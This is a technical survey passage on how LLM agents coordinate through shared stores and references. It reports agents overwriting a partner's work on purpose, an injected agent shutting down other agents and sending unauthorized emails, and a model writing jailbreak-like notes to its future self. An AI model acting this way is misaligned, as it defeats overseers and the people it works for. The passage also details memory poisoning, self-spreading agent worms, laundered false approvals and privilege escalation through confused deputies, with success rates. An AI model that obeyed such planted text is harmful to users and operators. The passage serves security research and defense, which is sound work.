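Agents can also use a shared store without anyone passing them labels. *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes a repository where agents leave attributed records of how they carried out their tasks, and agents that have never worked with them find those records by searching. Because nobody chooses what a given agent should read, the ranking of the search results has a lot of influence over what it reads.

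### Shared files compared with messages

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested three ways for agents to communicate on 30 computing tasks, from finding the largest number to sorting a list. The data was divided among 2 to 100 agents, and every agent had to give the complete answer. The agents could message individuals, broadcast to everyone, or write and read shared files. The table gives the percentage of agents that got the right answer and, in brackets, how many tokens the agents wrote compared with direct messaging.

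| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9 (1.00) | 40.4 (0.82) | 31.5 (0.85) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 (1.00) | 14.4 (0.26) | 16.0 (0.37) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5 (1.00) | 4.5 (0.93) | 9.5 (0.95) |

Shared files did worse than direct messages with every model, though by only one point with Qwen. Liu and colleagues write that files also did consistently worse than broadcasts, but their figures show this only for DeepSeek. Agents wrote fewer tokens when they used files, but the counts leave out the tokens they read, which is where a shared store could save or waste the most.

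One likely reason for the lower scores is that messages enter an agent's context automatically, while an agent has to open a file to read it. Agents also answered before they had enough information in 37% of about 300 classified runs, roughly half of which were successful. In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted its answer after hearing from 28 of them. These models are also much less capable than current ones, and a single GPT-OSS agent with all the data did better than a GPT-OSS team of any size.

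Mediratta and colleagues tested newer models on programming. Two agents each received a request from a different developer to change the same code. In "complementary" pairs, the two changes had to use a common interface. In "contradictory" pairs, the requests required different edits to the same lines, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. The agents worked on separate copies, and the researchers tried several ways of merging the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, with token use relative to a single agent in brackets.

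| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) |
| In parallel, coordinating through a shared file | 22% (1.63) | 71% (1.43) |
| In parallel, coordinating through inboxes | 32% (2.23) | 77% (1.39) |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's full request | 56% (2.74) | 83% (1.31) |
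| One after the other on the same copy | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) |

Agents scored higher with the inboxes than with the shared file, but the difference could easily be chance. Across six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools, the two were practically equal, at 28% and 27% on contradictory pairs and 64% each on complementary ones. Both channels carried the same kind of message, so this part of the experiment tests where to keep messages, not whether agents do better with stored results.

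In the last two rows, the agent could read the original request or code instead of a description of it. An agent that could read the other developer's request word for word did much better on contradictory pairs than one that had only what its partner chose to mention. An agent that started from its partner's finished code did about as well, with less than half the tokens. But this requires agents to work in turn, which doesn't scale, because the last of 100 agents would have to wait for the other 99.

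Blackboards have done well in two other comparisons, though neither isolates the effect of sharing. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), a blackboard team had one of the best scores on the MATH benchmark and the second-lowest token count, but three of its rivals spent many of their tokens searching for a good workflow. *PatchBoard* (2026) compared different blackboards on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text game. Its full system, which accepted only small edits in a fixed format and checked each one, solved more tasks than a blackboard where agents could write anything, at a much lower cost per success. A blackboard with structured entries but no checks on edits closed part of the cost gap, but still solved fewer tasks than the full system. Removing the fixed format from the full system more than doubled the tokens it needed per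 success.

None of these designs helps if agents don't use the store. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave pairs of agents a shared store without telling them to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40, but Claude Sonnet 5 coordinated in only 2 of 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. The main difference was whether the agents wrote anything to the store.

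Agents can also fail to read what others have shared. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had several users' agents share things like a compute budget or a group food order. In all four test environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. In the food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did. A scaffold for a shared store could similarly block an action until the agent has opened the relevant entries.

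### Overwritten entries

The simplest accident happens when two agents save to the same entry and the second save replaces the first. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one entry at the same time and the system kept only the last write, so work disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. The widely used frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI have no rule about which agent owns an entry, so they detect such conflicts afterwards, if at all.

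Version numbers are one way to detect conflicting edits to shared files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, which numbers the versions of every file. When an agent tries to save a file, STORM checks whether the version that agent last read is still current. For example, if two subagents have both read version 3 of a supplier list and one saves version 4, STORM treats the other's save as a conflict because that subagent hasn't read version 4.

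This catches accidental overwriting, but agents also overwrite each other on purpose. When Mediratta and colleagues had agents work in turn on contradictory requests, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. The agents satisfied both requests in only 26% of runs with an overwrite, compared with 55% of runs without one.

Showing the second agent who had changed what doubled the share of hand-offs with an overwrite, from 15% to 30%. The agents often compared their partner's edits with their own request, decided that the edits were failed attempts at it, and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as an existing feature and built on it. The next agent therefore needs to know what an entry's author was trying to do, as well as the author's name. A short description next to the name could supply this.

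### Outdated entries

An agent can also act on old information without overwriting anything. *CoAgent* (2026) gives an example from running online services. Agent A is repairing a service called geo, while agent B sets up geo-canary, a trial copy that should match it. Before A finishes, B looks up which software geo is running and installs it on the copy. A then completes the repair, and the two services no longer match. Each agent did its task correctly and wrote only to its own entry. *CoAgent* concludes that partitioning entries between agents doesn't prevent this bug, because it restricts only what they write and the bug comes from what they read.

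Some well-known database methods for preventing such problems check for conflicts only when somebody saves. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) tested one such method, snapshot isolation, on a team that handled support tickets. In three sessions, one agent wrote a ticket and then revised it, while a second agent read the first version and handed the case on. The second agent had saved nothing, so the system never checked whether its information was current. The system could likewise miss outdated information when an agent reads an entry and then passes a label to another agent. Locking an entry before anyone reads it prevents this, but an agent that can't get the lock has to abandon what it was doing.

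If entries never change, a reference can only return what its sender saw, but that content can be out of date. Suppose a supplier sends a corrected contract after subagent A has marked up the original. A reference to A's version will keep returning the old terms, so something has to tell the agents that a newer version exists. *Token Coherence* suggests borrowing a method from computer processors, which mark their local copies of data as out of date when the original changes and fetch the new content only when they next need it.

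Fetching the new version doesn't correct the conclusions an agent has already drawn from the old one. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) presents Concord, a system that handles outdated file contents in an agent's context but doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions based on them. If the parent has already ranked 300 suppliers, correcting contract 212 doesn't change the ranking until something prompts the parent to redo it. Ought's idea of marking dependent workspaces as stale would cover this case, but the scaffold would have to record which entries each agent opened.

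### Deleted entries

A reference can outlast the content it points to. *Quine* (2026) runs every agent as an ordinary operating system process. When an agent finishes, its working memory disappears but its files remain. If a subagent returned the name of something in its working memory, the parent would have a reference to content that no longer exists. The problem might not be discovered until much later, when a third agent tried to open the reference.

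The best outcome is then a clear error. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a simulated auction in which the model sent a message to an agent name that didn't exist. The system reported that the name wasn't registered, and on its next turn the model addressed the three bidders correctly. A much worse outcome occurs when another result has taken over the old file name, whether by accident or because somebody swapped the file deliberately, since the reference then opens normally but returns the wrong content.

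Deleting an entry from the shared store matters more when agents pass references instead of text. A subagent's report passed as text remains in the parent's conversation record, but if the parent only held a path, the store may have had the only copy. The scaffold therefore shouldn't delete an entry while any running agent still holds a reference to it, which is hard to determine when agents can write paths into notes and prompts.

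### One early error in many contexts

Agents that share an entry also share its mistakes. Suppose the first subagent to finish wrongly writes in a common glossary that "delivered" in these contracts means the supplier pays for insurance. Another 299 subagents open the glossary and mark up their contracts accordingly. To the parent, this looks like 300 independent readings that agree.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) calls this "legitimacy by repetition" and argues that a stronger model wouldn't solve it because the system lacks a rule for settling conflicts. The paper proposes putting a program between the agents and the store to decide between conflicting claims by fixed rules, which take into account each claim's source and how reliable that source has been.

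References make such an error easier to trace if agents use them. If each of the 299 subagents cites the glossary entry it relied on, a program can count their reports as one source for the definition, and when the entry is corrected, the citations show which contracts to recheck. That link is lost if the subagents copy the definition into their reports instead.

Cao and colleagues take a more cautious approach and hide unfinished work from other agents. They argue that in an open workspace, other agents see a mistake immediately, cite it and build on it. Their subagents work in separate directories, so a mistake stays there unless the file passes validation. This separation also keeps useful partial results from other agents.

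### A thousand agents and one database

The largest of these teams used Claude to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Zhang, Peng and colleagues in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

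A platform called Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. Any agent could query the graph for unproved pieces that were ready to work on. Each statement and its proof had a separate file, so dozens of agents could work without editing the same file.

In November, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and much simpler tools. One agent was the lead and 999 were helpers, each on its own virtual machine. They shared a Git repository, which stores every version of the project's files, and a Postgres database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Anthropic chose a database partly because it can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. Anthropic had the lead assign work to the helpers but gave the agents no other instructions on how to organize themselves.

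The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first project, and its proof was a seventh as long. The comparison favors the new arrangement, because the agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. Still, the project shows that a team of this size can coordinate through a general-purpose store.

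The hierarchy may have helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, giving a clear prompt and getting back a response or an artifact. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals.

Lean also suits references unusually well. To use a lemma, an agent needs only its name and statement, and Lean has already checked the proof. A helper can therefore build on thousands of lines that neither it nor the lead has read. The notes in the database had no such guarantee, so a helper that read that an approach was hopeless had to trust the agent that wrote the note or try the approach again.

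## Injected instructions that wait in stored results

A reference can lead to the right file and still be dangerous to open if an outsider wrote part of that file. In the contracts example, if subagent 212 returns a label, the supplier's planted sentence about renewal stays in the store after the run ends. Months later, an agent that handles payments might open the file to check a price and read that sentence.

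| | Return by text | Return by reference |
|---|---|---|
| Models that read the sentence | Subagent 212, and the parent if the answer repeats it | Subagent 212 and every agent that later opens the file |
| Delay | Minutes, within one run | Until an agent opens the file, perhaps months later |
| Readers' permissions | The subagent's and the parent's, which the developer knows in advance | Those of whichever agent opens the file |
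| Origin of the sentence | Hard to tell once the subagent has worked it into an answer | Known if the store records that the supplier wrote it, but lost if the store lists only the subagent that saved the file |

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) describe the danger as three events that must happen in order. Somebody writes outside text to a file, a model later reads the file, and the model then does something risky, such as sending a message or running a program. They call a read "exposed" if the content reaches a model, and "opaque" if an ordinary program opens the file and passes on only something limited, such as an error code.

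In conventional security, reading a file mainly threatens its confidentiality, while writing to it threatens its integrity. When a language model reads a file, integrity is also at risk, because the text can change what the model does next. Zha and Wang consider this the greater of the two risks.

### Text stored today and opened next month

Researchers have studied this delay mostly in assistants with a memory, which save facts about the user and retrieve the relevant ones in later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures attacks on such a memory by how often an outsider's instruction gets stored and, separately, how often a stored instruction changes the agent's behavior in a later session.

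*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes an earlier attack that needed only ordinary queries to the agent. The attack reportedly got its entry stored more than 95% of the time and produced the intended behavior more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but largely in idealized settings.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker less access. The attacker controls only a document that the user asks the assistant to process, can't see the memory, and plays no part in later sessions. The researchers paired news articles, legal filings, code and other documents with false memories about the user. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the assistant's conversation, such as the user's supposed preferences, and in 200 it concerned how the assistant should use its tools.

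They tested the later steps in new sessions without the document. Half the sessions had a request related to the false memory, and half had an unrelated one. The table gives percentages. The last three columns are for memories about tools, and the last of these counts only sessions with a related request where the memory was in the model's context.

| Model | Stored a memory about conversation | Stored a memory about tools | Retrieved for a related request | Retrieved for an unrelated request | Acted on |
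|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 96 | 13 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 13 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 95 | 15 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 95 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 95 | 13 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 94 | 14 | 60 |

The models differed most in what they stored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly all the false memories about tools, but when the researchers put such memories in its store, it acted on 60% of those it saw in related sessions. A model that screens documents carefully can therefore still act on false memories once they are stored. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false memories when its scaffold was modeled on Claude's or Gemini's.

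End to end, the attack changed the assistant's behavior in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3% to 66% of related tasks with tools. It worked at most 5% of the time on unrelated requests.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. The researchers had picked attacks that had already worked, so the results show that real products were vulnerable but don't measure how often a typical attack would succeed.

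Storing only selected facts from each conversation doesn't reliably keep planted ones out. An attack in *MemPoison* (2026) succeeded up to 95% of the time against memory systems that do this. A second paper, also titled *MemPoison* (2026), tested ten agents that answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly with a clean memory. With planted entries and no defenses, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted toward the attacker's choice. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than entries from user input, which is a particular problem for stores that agents share.

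A model can also answer safely while a malicious instruction remains in the store. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a user who spread an attack over three sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol and its subagents. The user had them add a harmless rule to a memory file, then expanded it into a rule to skip permission checks, and finally asked for a protected system file. The model consulted two subagents and didn't open the protected file. But nobody removed the rule, so any later session that reads the memory file will also read the rule.

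Companies already use this delay for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, both to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 legitimate companies, including health and finance businesses.

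This was real abuse, unlike the experiments above, but Microsoft didn't report how many assistants stored the request or changed their advice because of it. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviors reported earlier.

### Written with few permissions, opened with many

The person who writes an entry may have far fewer permissions than the agent that opens it. AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for support tickets. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding that November. Aaron Costello of AppOmni set up a user who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The text then moved through the system as follows:

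1. The user saved a ticket with an instruction in its description.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorize the ticket, and the agent read the description.
3. The agent couldn't edit records itself, so the platform found another agent that could.
4. That agent copied the text of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read it.

ServiceNow's agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, here the administrator, even when following text from somebody else. This contradicts David C's recommendation that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it reads. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role.

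ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The company told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has an interest in publicizing the problem. AppOmni doesn't mention any case of criminals using the technique.

In the contracts example, subagent 212 might be allowed only to read and report. But if it stores its result, the harm a successful injection can do depends on the permissions of the most powerful agent that will ever open the file, and the developer may not have built that agent yet.

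Zha and Wang report the same kind of escalation between agents in all three open-source agent frameworks they tested, which they left unnamed to give the developers time to fix the problem. An agent that could only handle files and messages passed an outsider's text to an agent that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the instruction it contained. They don't report how many attempts this took.

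### Entries that lead to more copies

An agent that opens a planted instruction may write it into a new entry or message, which other agents then open. Work on this kind of spread began in 2024. The Morris II experiments used text that made email assistants forward it, and *Prompt Infection* described text that copies itself from one agent to the next within a team. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such early attacks spread only one hop and ended once the assistant stopped retrieving the infected email.

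Zhang and Wei's team tested a more persistent version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. OpenClaw loads its standing instructions from files at the start of every session. The researchers used a script to infect one agent and let it talk to another. An attack counted as successful if the second agent wrote the injected text into its standing instructions, followed it after a restart, and passed it on.

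This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The infected agent had up to three attempts of eight turns each. All trials ran on a private network, with OpenClaw on its default settings.

The researchers compared three ways of passing the text to the next agent. They also followed 30 chains for each method through up to five agents, apparently using only MiniMax-M2.5.

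| What the infected agent sent | Success in all trials | Average chain length | Success at each further hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| A recommendation to install an add-on | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| The instruction itself, as a message | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

The first two methods pass a reference, which preserves a planted instruction just as it would a useful report. The text stays on a web page or in a package, so every agent opens an identical copy. When an agent instead has to write out the instruction, it changes the wording. After several hops, an order from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a peer, which the next agent was less likely to follow.

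Rewording isn't a dependable safeguard, though. Zha and Wang found that an attacker can prepare text so that more of its effect survives summaries and paraphrases. Their attack passed through three agents in each framework and through a chain that crossed from one framework to another.

Once an OpenClaw agent had stored the injected instruction, the text was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials. Some agents also passed it on without executing it. Kimi K2.5 stored the text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but executed it in only 48%, often because it refused to run the command after the restart. A company that watches only for harmful commands would miss agents that pass the instruction on without executing it.

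Other groups have seen similar behavior:

- In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an outsider edited a file that an agent reread across sessions. The agent tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server, sent unauthorized emails, and shared the file with other agents.
- OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.
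- Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that text can spread through the files that hold agents' standing prompts. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), a one-paragraph warning reduced the spread to almost nothing.

These demonstrations don't show that such text is spreading among agents in ordinary use. The success of a one-paragraph warning suggests that spread depends heavily on how a system is set up. Zhang and Wei's team found that OpenClaw's existing isolation setting stopped their attack completely, but none of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined had the settings that would break the cycle turned on.

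### Outside text that looks like a colleague's work

If the store shows that contract 212 came from a supplier, an agent that opens it has a reason to be careful. But if the agent instead opens another agent's note that restates the supplier's sentence as "the user wants this contract renewed", the sentence looks like an instruction from the user. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this laundering. A system loses the record of where a text came from, and the text then appears to have more authority than its source warrants. Checking the wording when an agent opens the text can't restore that record.

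*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) names three ways this can happen. An agent can summarize outside text in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat the text, or several entries that originate with the same outsider can appear to confirm one another.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) measured the first of these in nine open-source coding agents. Before a model summarizes a full context, five of the agents turn the conversation into one long text in which only written labels show who said what. Text in a file or web page can imitate the user's label. The other four record each message's speaker in a separate field that outside text can't change.

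Dabirsiaghi planted the same false approval in a tool's output in 15 trials for each coding agent. The summaries presented the approval as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of trials with written labels, and in none with separate fields. The summaries made with separate fields often still included the false approval, but as something the agent had read in a document.

Later summaries didn't correct the mistake. With the coding agent pi, 67% of summaries attributed the text to the user after one round, and the share was the same after five. New agents that received such summaries usually treated the instruction as genuine. Dabirsiaghi gave them a task that required changing a file the summary said to leave alone, and recorded how often they planned to avoid it:

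- in 98% of cases when the user really had given the instruction
- in 92% when an outsider had planted it
- in 6% when nobody had given it

An outsider could use this to steer a code review away from a particular file.

A false approval to run a command also worked as well as a real one. With about 26,000 tokens of history before the summary, new agents ran the command in five out of five trials with each kind of approval. With 263,000 tokens, they ran it in two out of five with each. Five trials are too few to give precise rates, and the command was harmless. When Dabirsiaghi tried a command that would have stolen login details, the agent never ran it, even when it believed the user had approved.

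In live runs of the full pi program, the attack worked about half the time, and the agent never ran the command when the planted text was absent. In these runs, the agent had read the outside text itself before summarizing and had often objected to it. When the summary included both the objection and the false approval, the objection could stop the attack, so it is worth storing an agent's reasons for distrusting content next to that content.

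These experiments used summaries rather than references, so a system that passes only text can also make injected instructions look legitimate by hiding their source. A reference to the original web page would let a later agent see where the approval came from, as long as the agent opened the page and the store recorded its source.

Laundering can also happen when one agent asks another for something. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware on the machine they ran on. Seventeen did so when the instruction was in the user's prompt, and 15 when it was in a document they retrieved. All 18 did when the request came from another agent, which had picked it up from a poisoned document. The models date from July 2025 or earlier, and every tested agent could run commands on its machine.

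*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found a much lower success rate, 31%, for instructions passed between agents. It also points out that filters on a system's outer boundary never inspect these internal messages. A shared store has the same weakness if the system checks text only when it arrives from outside.

One remedy is to label every entry with its source and keep that label with the text wherever it goes. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that gives little weight to claims from the web. No false claim succeeded when it came directly from a web page, but every one succeeded when a trusted tool had taken it in and repeated it. Attack success returned to zero when the web label stayed with the claim as it passed through the tool, though the paper leaves building such tracking to future work. Distrust also reduced accuracy when true corrections came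 from a low-trust source. On the questions that needed those corrections, accuracy fell from 100% to an average of 54%.

Labels also can't show whether a text is safe. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that a label records how a text arrived, and that trusted sources can be wrong. The requests behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons arrive in the user's message box, so a system that labels text by where it entered would label them as the user's words.

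The system's own model can also write such an instruction. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*, reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) in one training run of an unreleased model. The model had written them for itself to read after its context was reset, and at least one changed its later behavior. A label naming the author would have marked these summaries as internal work.

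Zha and Wang cautiously treat everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. Applying this rule to the contracts makes every subagent's report untrusted, and the parent too once it has read one. The rule keeps untrusted text from losing that label when a model summarizes it, but it also labels a lot of harmless work untrusted.

### When references reduce the exposure

Text can't influence a model that never opens it, so references reduce exposure to injected instructions when most stored text stays unopened, when programs can process it without showing it to a model, or when only agents with few permissions open it. References increase exposure when many agents open the same text, when the store remains after the task ends, or when a later reader can do more than the parent could.

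Suppose the parent can send renewal letters. If the subagents return full text, the parent reads contract 212. If they return references and the parent opens five of the 300 contracts, with the planted sentence having no effect on which ones, the chance that it opens contract 212 is 5 in 300, or about 1.7%. If a new parent does the same every month for a year, the chance that at least one of the 12 parents reads contract 212 is about 18%. That is still much better than reading it every time, although a supplier may be able to make its contract look worth opening.

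The low success rates for unrelated requests in *Hidden in Memory* reflect the same advantage. Most planted memories did nothing in those sessions because the system didn't retrieve them. This protection disappears when a scaffold opens stored text automatically. OpenClaw, for example, loads its standing instructions into the agent's context in every session, whatever the task, so storing them in a file doesn't reduce how often the model reads them.

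The number of readers matters as well. If each opening has a probability p of causing harm, and the openings are independent, the chance of harm after m openings is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If an injected sentence has a 5% chance of fooling a model each time a stored result is opened, and the openings are independent, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 openings. Real openings aren't independent, because a sentence that fails to fool a model once will probably fail again on a similar task. But it may still fool an agent with a different model or task.

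Some jobs expose many subagents to the same injected sentence. When the system compares every contract with every other, 299 subagents open contract 212. Even if they can only read and report, the parent receives 299 reports that the sentence may have influenced, rather than the one it would receive if each subagent only summarized its own contract.

How long a reader keeps the text also matters. *AgentSys* (2026) identifies persistence as a critical part of prompt injection, because outside text enters an agent's working memory. A parent that opens contract 212 to check a price normally keeps the supplier's sentence in its context while it decides about the other 299 contracts and writes the letters. If a subagent opens the contract instead, it can return the price and end, and its context is then discarded. But if the subagent also saves a note about what it found, the next agent to open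 the note may read the supplier's sentence again.

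## Forged, swapped and over-privileged references

Even if every supplier wrote an honest contract, the references that reach the parent could still cause harm. A subagent might return the path of a file it has no right to read, or somebody might replace a file after the parent has checked it. A file name can contain instructions, and opening a web address can send private data to whoever runs the site.

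### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's essay *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler saved debugging information in any file the user named. It also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to save the debugging information in it. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare lost the records.

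Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. Some of its permissions came from the user and others from the company, and it had no way to indicate which it was using when it asked to open a file. Checking for dangerous file names wasn't practical, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reasons to write there. The staff added a command for choosing between the two sets of permissions, but some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for opening a file, it contained 14 "and"s and "or"s.

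Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that also gives its holder permission to use whatever it refers to. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler has a separate one for the statistics file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler. But anybody can learn or guess a file name, and the system then has to work out whose permissions apply.

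### A path the subagent can't open

Suppose subagent 212 is allowed to read only its own contract, and a planted sentence causes it to return the path of the payroll file as the location of its work. The subagent can't open that file, but the parent can. If the parent opens it with its own permissions, everyone's salary enters the context the parent uses to write letters to suppliers.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using a set R of permitted pairs, each made up of a requester and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource t for a user u, and

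(u, t) ∉ R but (agent, t) ∈ R

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to read the HR database asks an agent for all salaries, and the agent, which is allowed to read it, answers. With references, the subagent that supplied the label is in the employee's position, and the parent that opens it is in the agent's.

Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, for reasons that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance. Permissions pass through a chain of people, operators, subagents and services. The harmful request arrives inside a document or an email. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a payment request. The agent forwards the request to a finance subagent without passing on the read-only restriction, and the payment service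 makes the payment because the login is valid.

Models also tend to comply with such requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. Common software doesn't make up for this weakness. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a default set-up against four core threats in delegation between agents, and the set-up failed all four tests. Three of four popular frameworks came with no confinement for agents, and the fourth had only some.

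### Permission that travels with the label

A language model can't hold a capability itself, because everything in its context is text, which a model can copy or invent. The scaffold can hold capabilities for it, in a separate table for each agent. Each row lists a short label, the stored entry it stands for and what the agent may do with that entry. Ought's local labels already work much like this. A subagent's return would then work like this:

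1. Subagent 212 asks to return #3.
2. The scaffold looks for #3 in that subagent's table and rejects the return if it finds no such row.
3. The scaffold adds the entry to the parent's table under a new label, #85, with at most the permissions the subagent had.
4. When the parent opens #85, the scaffold applies the permissions in that row and ignores any others the parent has.

Subagent 212 can no longer use the payroll file's path, because its table has no row for the file. But this protection fails if the parent has another tool that opens any path, because the subagent could put the path in an ordinary message to the parent, which might then open the file.

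*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same principle to whole tasks. A trusted program turns the user's request into a grant that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations, where the data may go and how many times agents may delegate further. Each delegation can narrow the grant but never widen it.

Capabilities don't stop an agent from misusing a reference it rightly holds. If the parent needs the payroll file for another job, its table includes that file, and a sentence in a contract may still lead it to open the file and quote from it. Hardy's compiler would use each capability for one purpose because its programmer wrote it that way, whereas a model chooses how to use a capability each time. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from such attacks and relates it to information-flow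 integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results. For an agent, that means tracking what it has read as well as what it may open.

The tables also let an operator revoke access by deleting a row, but text that an agent has already opened stays in its context. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends interrupting agents mid-task when permissions change. Stopping only the parent isn't enough, since its subagents may keep running.

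### Labels that outsiders can guess or find

Protocols that connect systems from different companies mostly use names and check permissions when someone presents one. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol made these checks more important by removing sessions, in which a server kept a record of what a client had done earlier. To keep state between calls, a server now returns a handle, which the model includes in later calls.

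Alexander (2026) proposed the change in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. In its main example, an agent sends out subagents to shop. They can all add items to one basket using a shared handle, and each has a separate handle for its own browser. Handles will also end up in chat logs, subagents' prompts and text that people copy and paste. Alexander's rule is "Possession is not authorization", so a server should check the handle together with the caller's identity on every call.

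A server without logins can't do this, so anyone who has the handle can use it. For that case, Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. At a billion guesses a second, finding one particular 128-bit handle would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average.

JFrog's *oatpp-mcp prompt hijacking* (2025) reports that one server used an object's memory address as a session ID. These IDs were predictable and could recur, so an attacker on the same network could guess future ones, take over other clients' sessions and send them malicious responses. According to Alexander, the session manager in the protocol's official Python software looked up sessions by ID alone, so any logged-in user who obtained someone else's session ID could take over that session.

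The Model Context Protocol's guidance now addresses both faults. Its *Security Best practices* says that servers with logins must verify every request and must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. They should also use random handles and tie each one to a user. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) lets a server return a handle for a job that is still running, and requires a permission check on every request about that job. Chang and McCaffrey removed the command for listing jobs because a server that can't identify its callers can't limit the list to each caller's own jobs.

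The Agent2Agent protocol has a similar rule. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that version 1.0 requires a check on every operation, before any lookup that might reveal whether a task exists.

These rules block other users but do little to restrict subagent 212. The parent and all 300 subagents work for the same user, so they all pass a check on the user's identity. To tell them apart, the server needs a separate identity for each agent, or the scaffold needs tables like the ones above.

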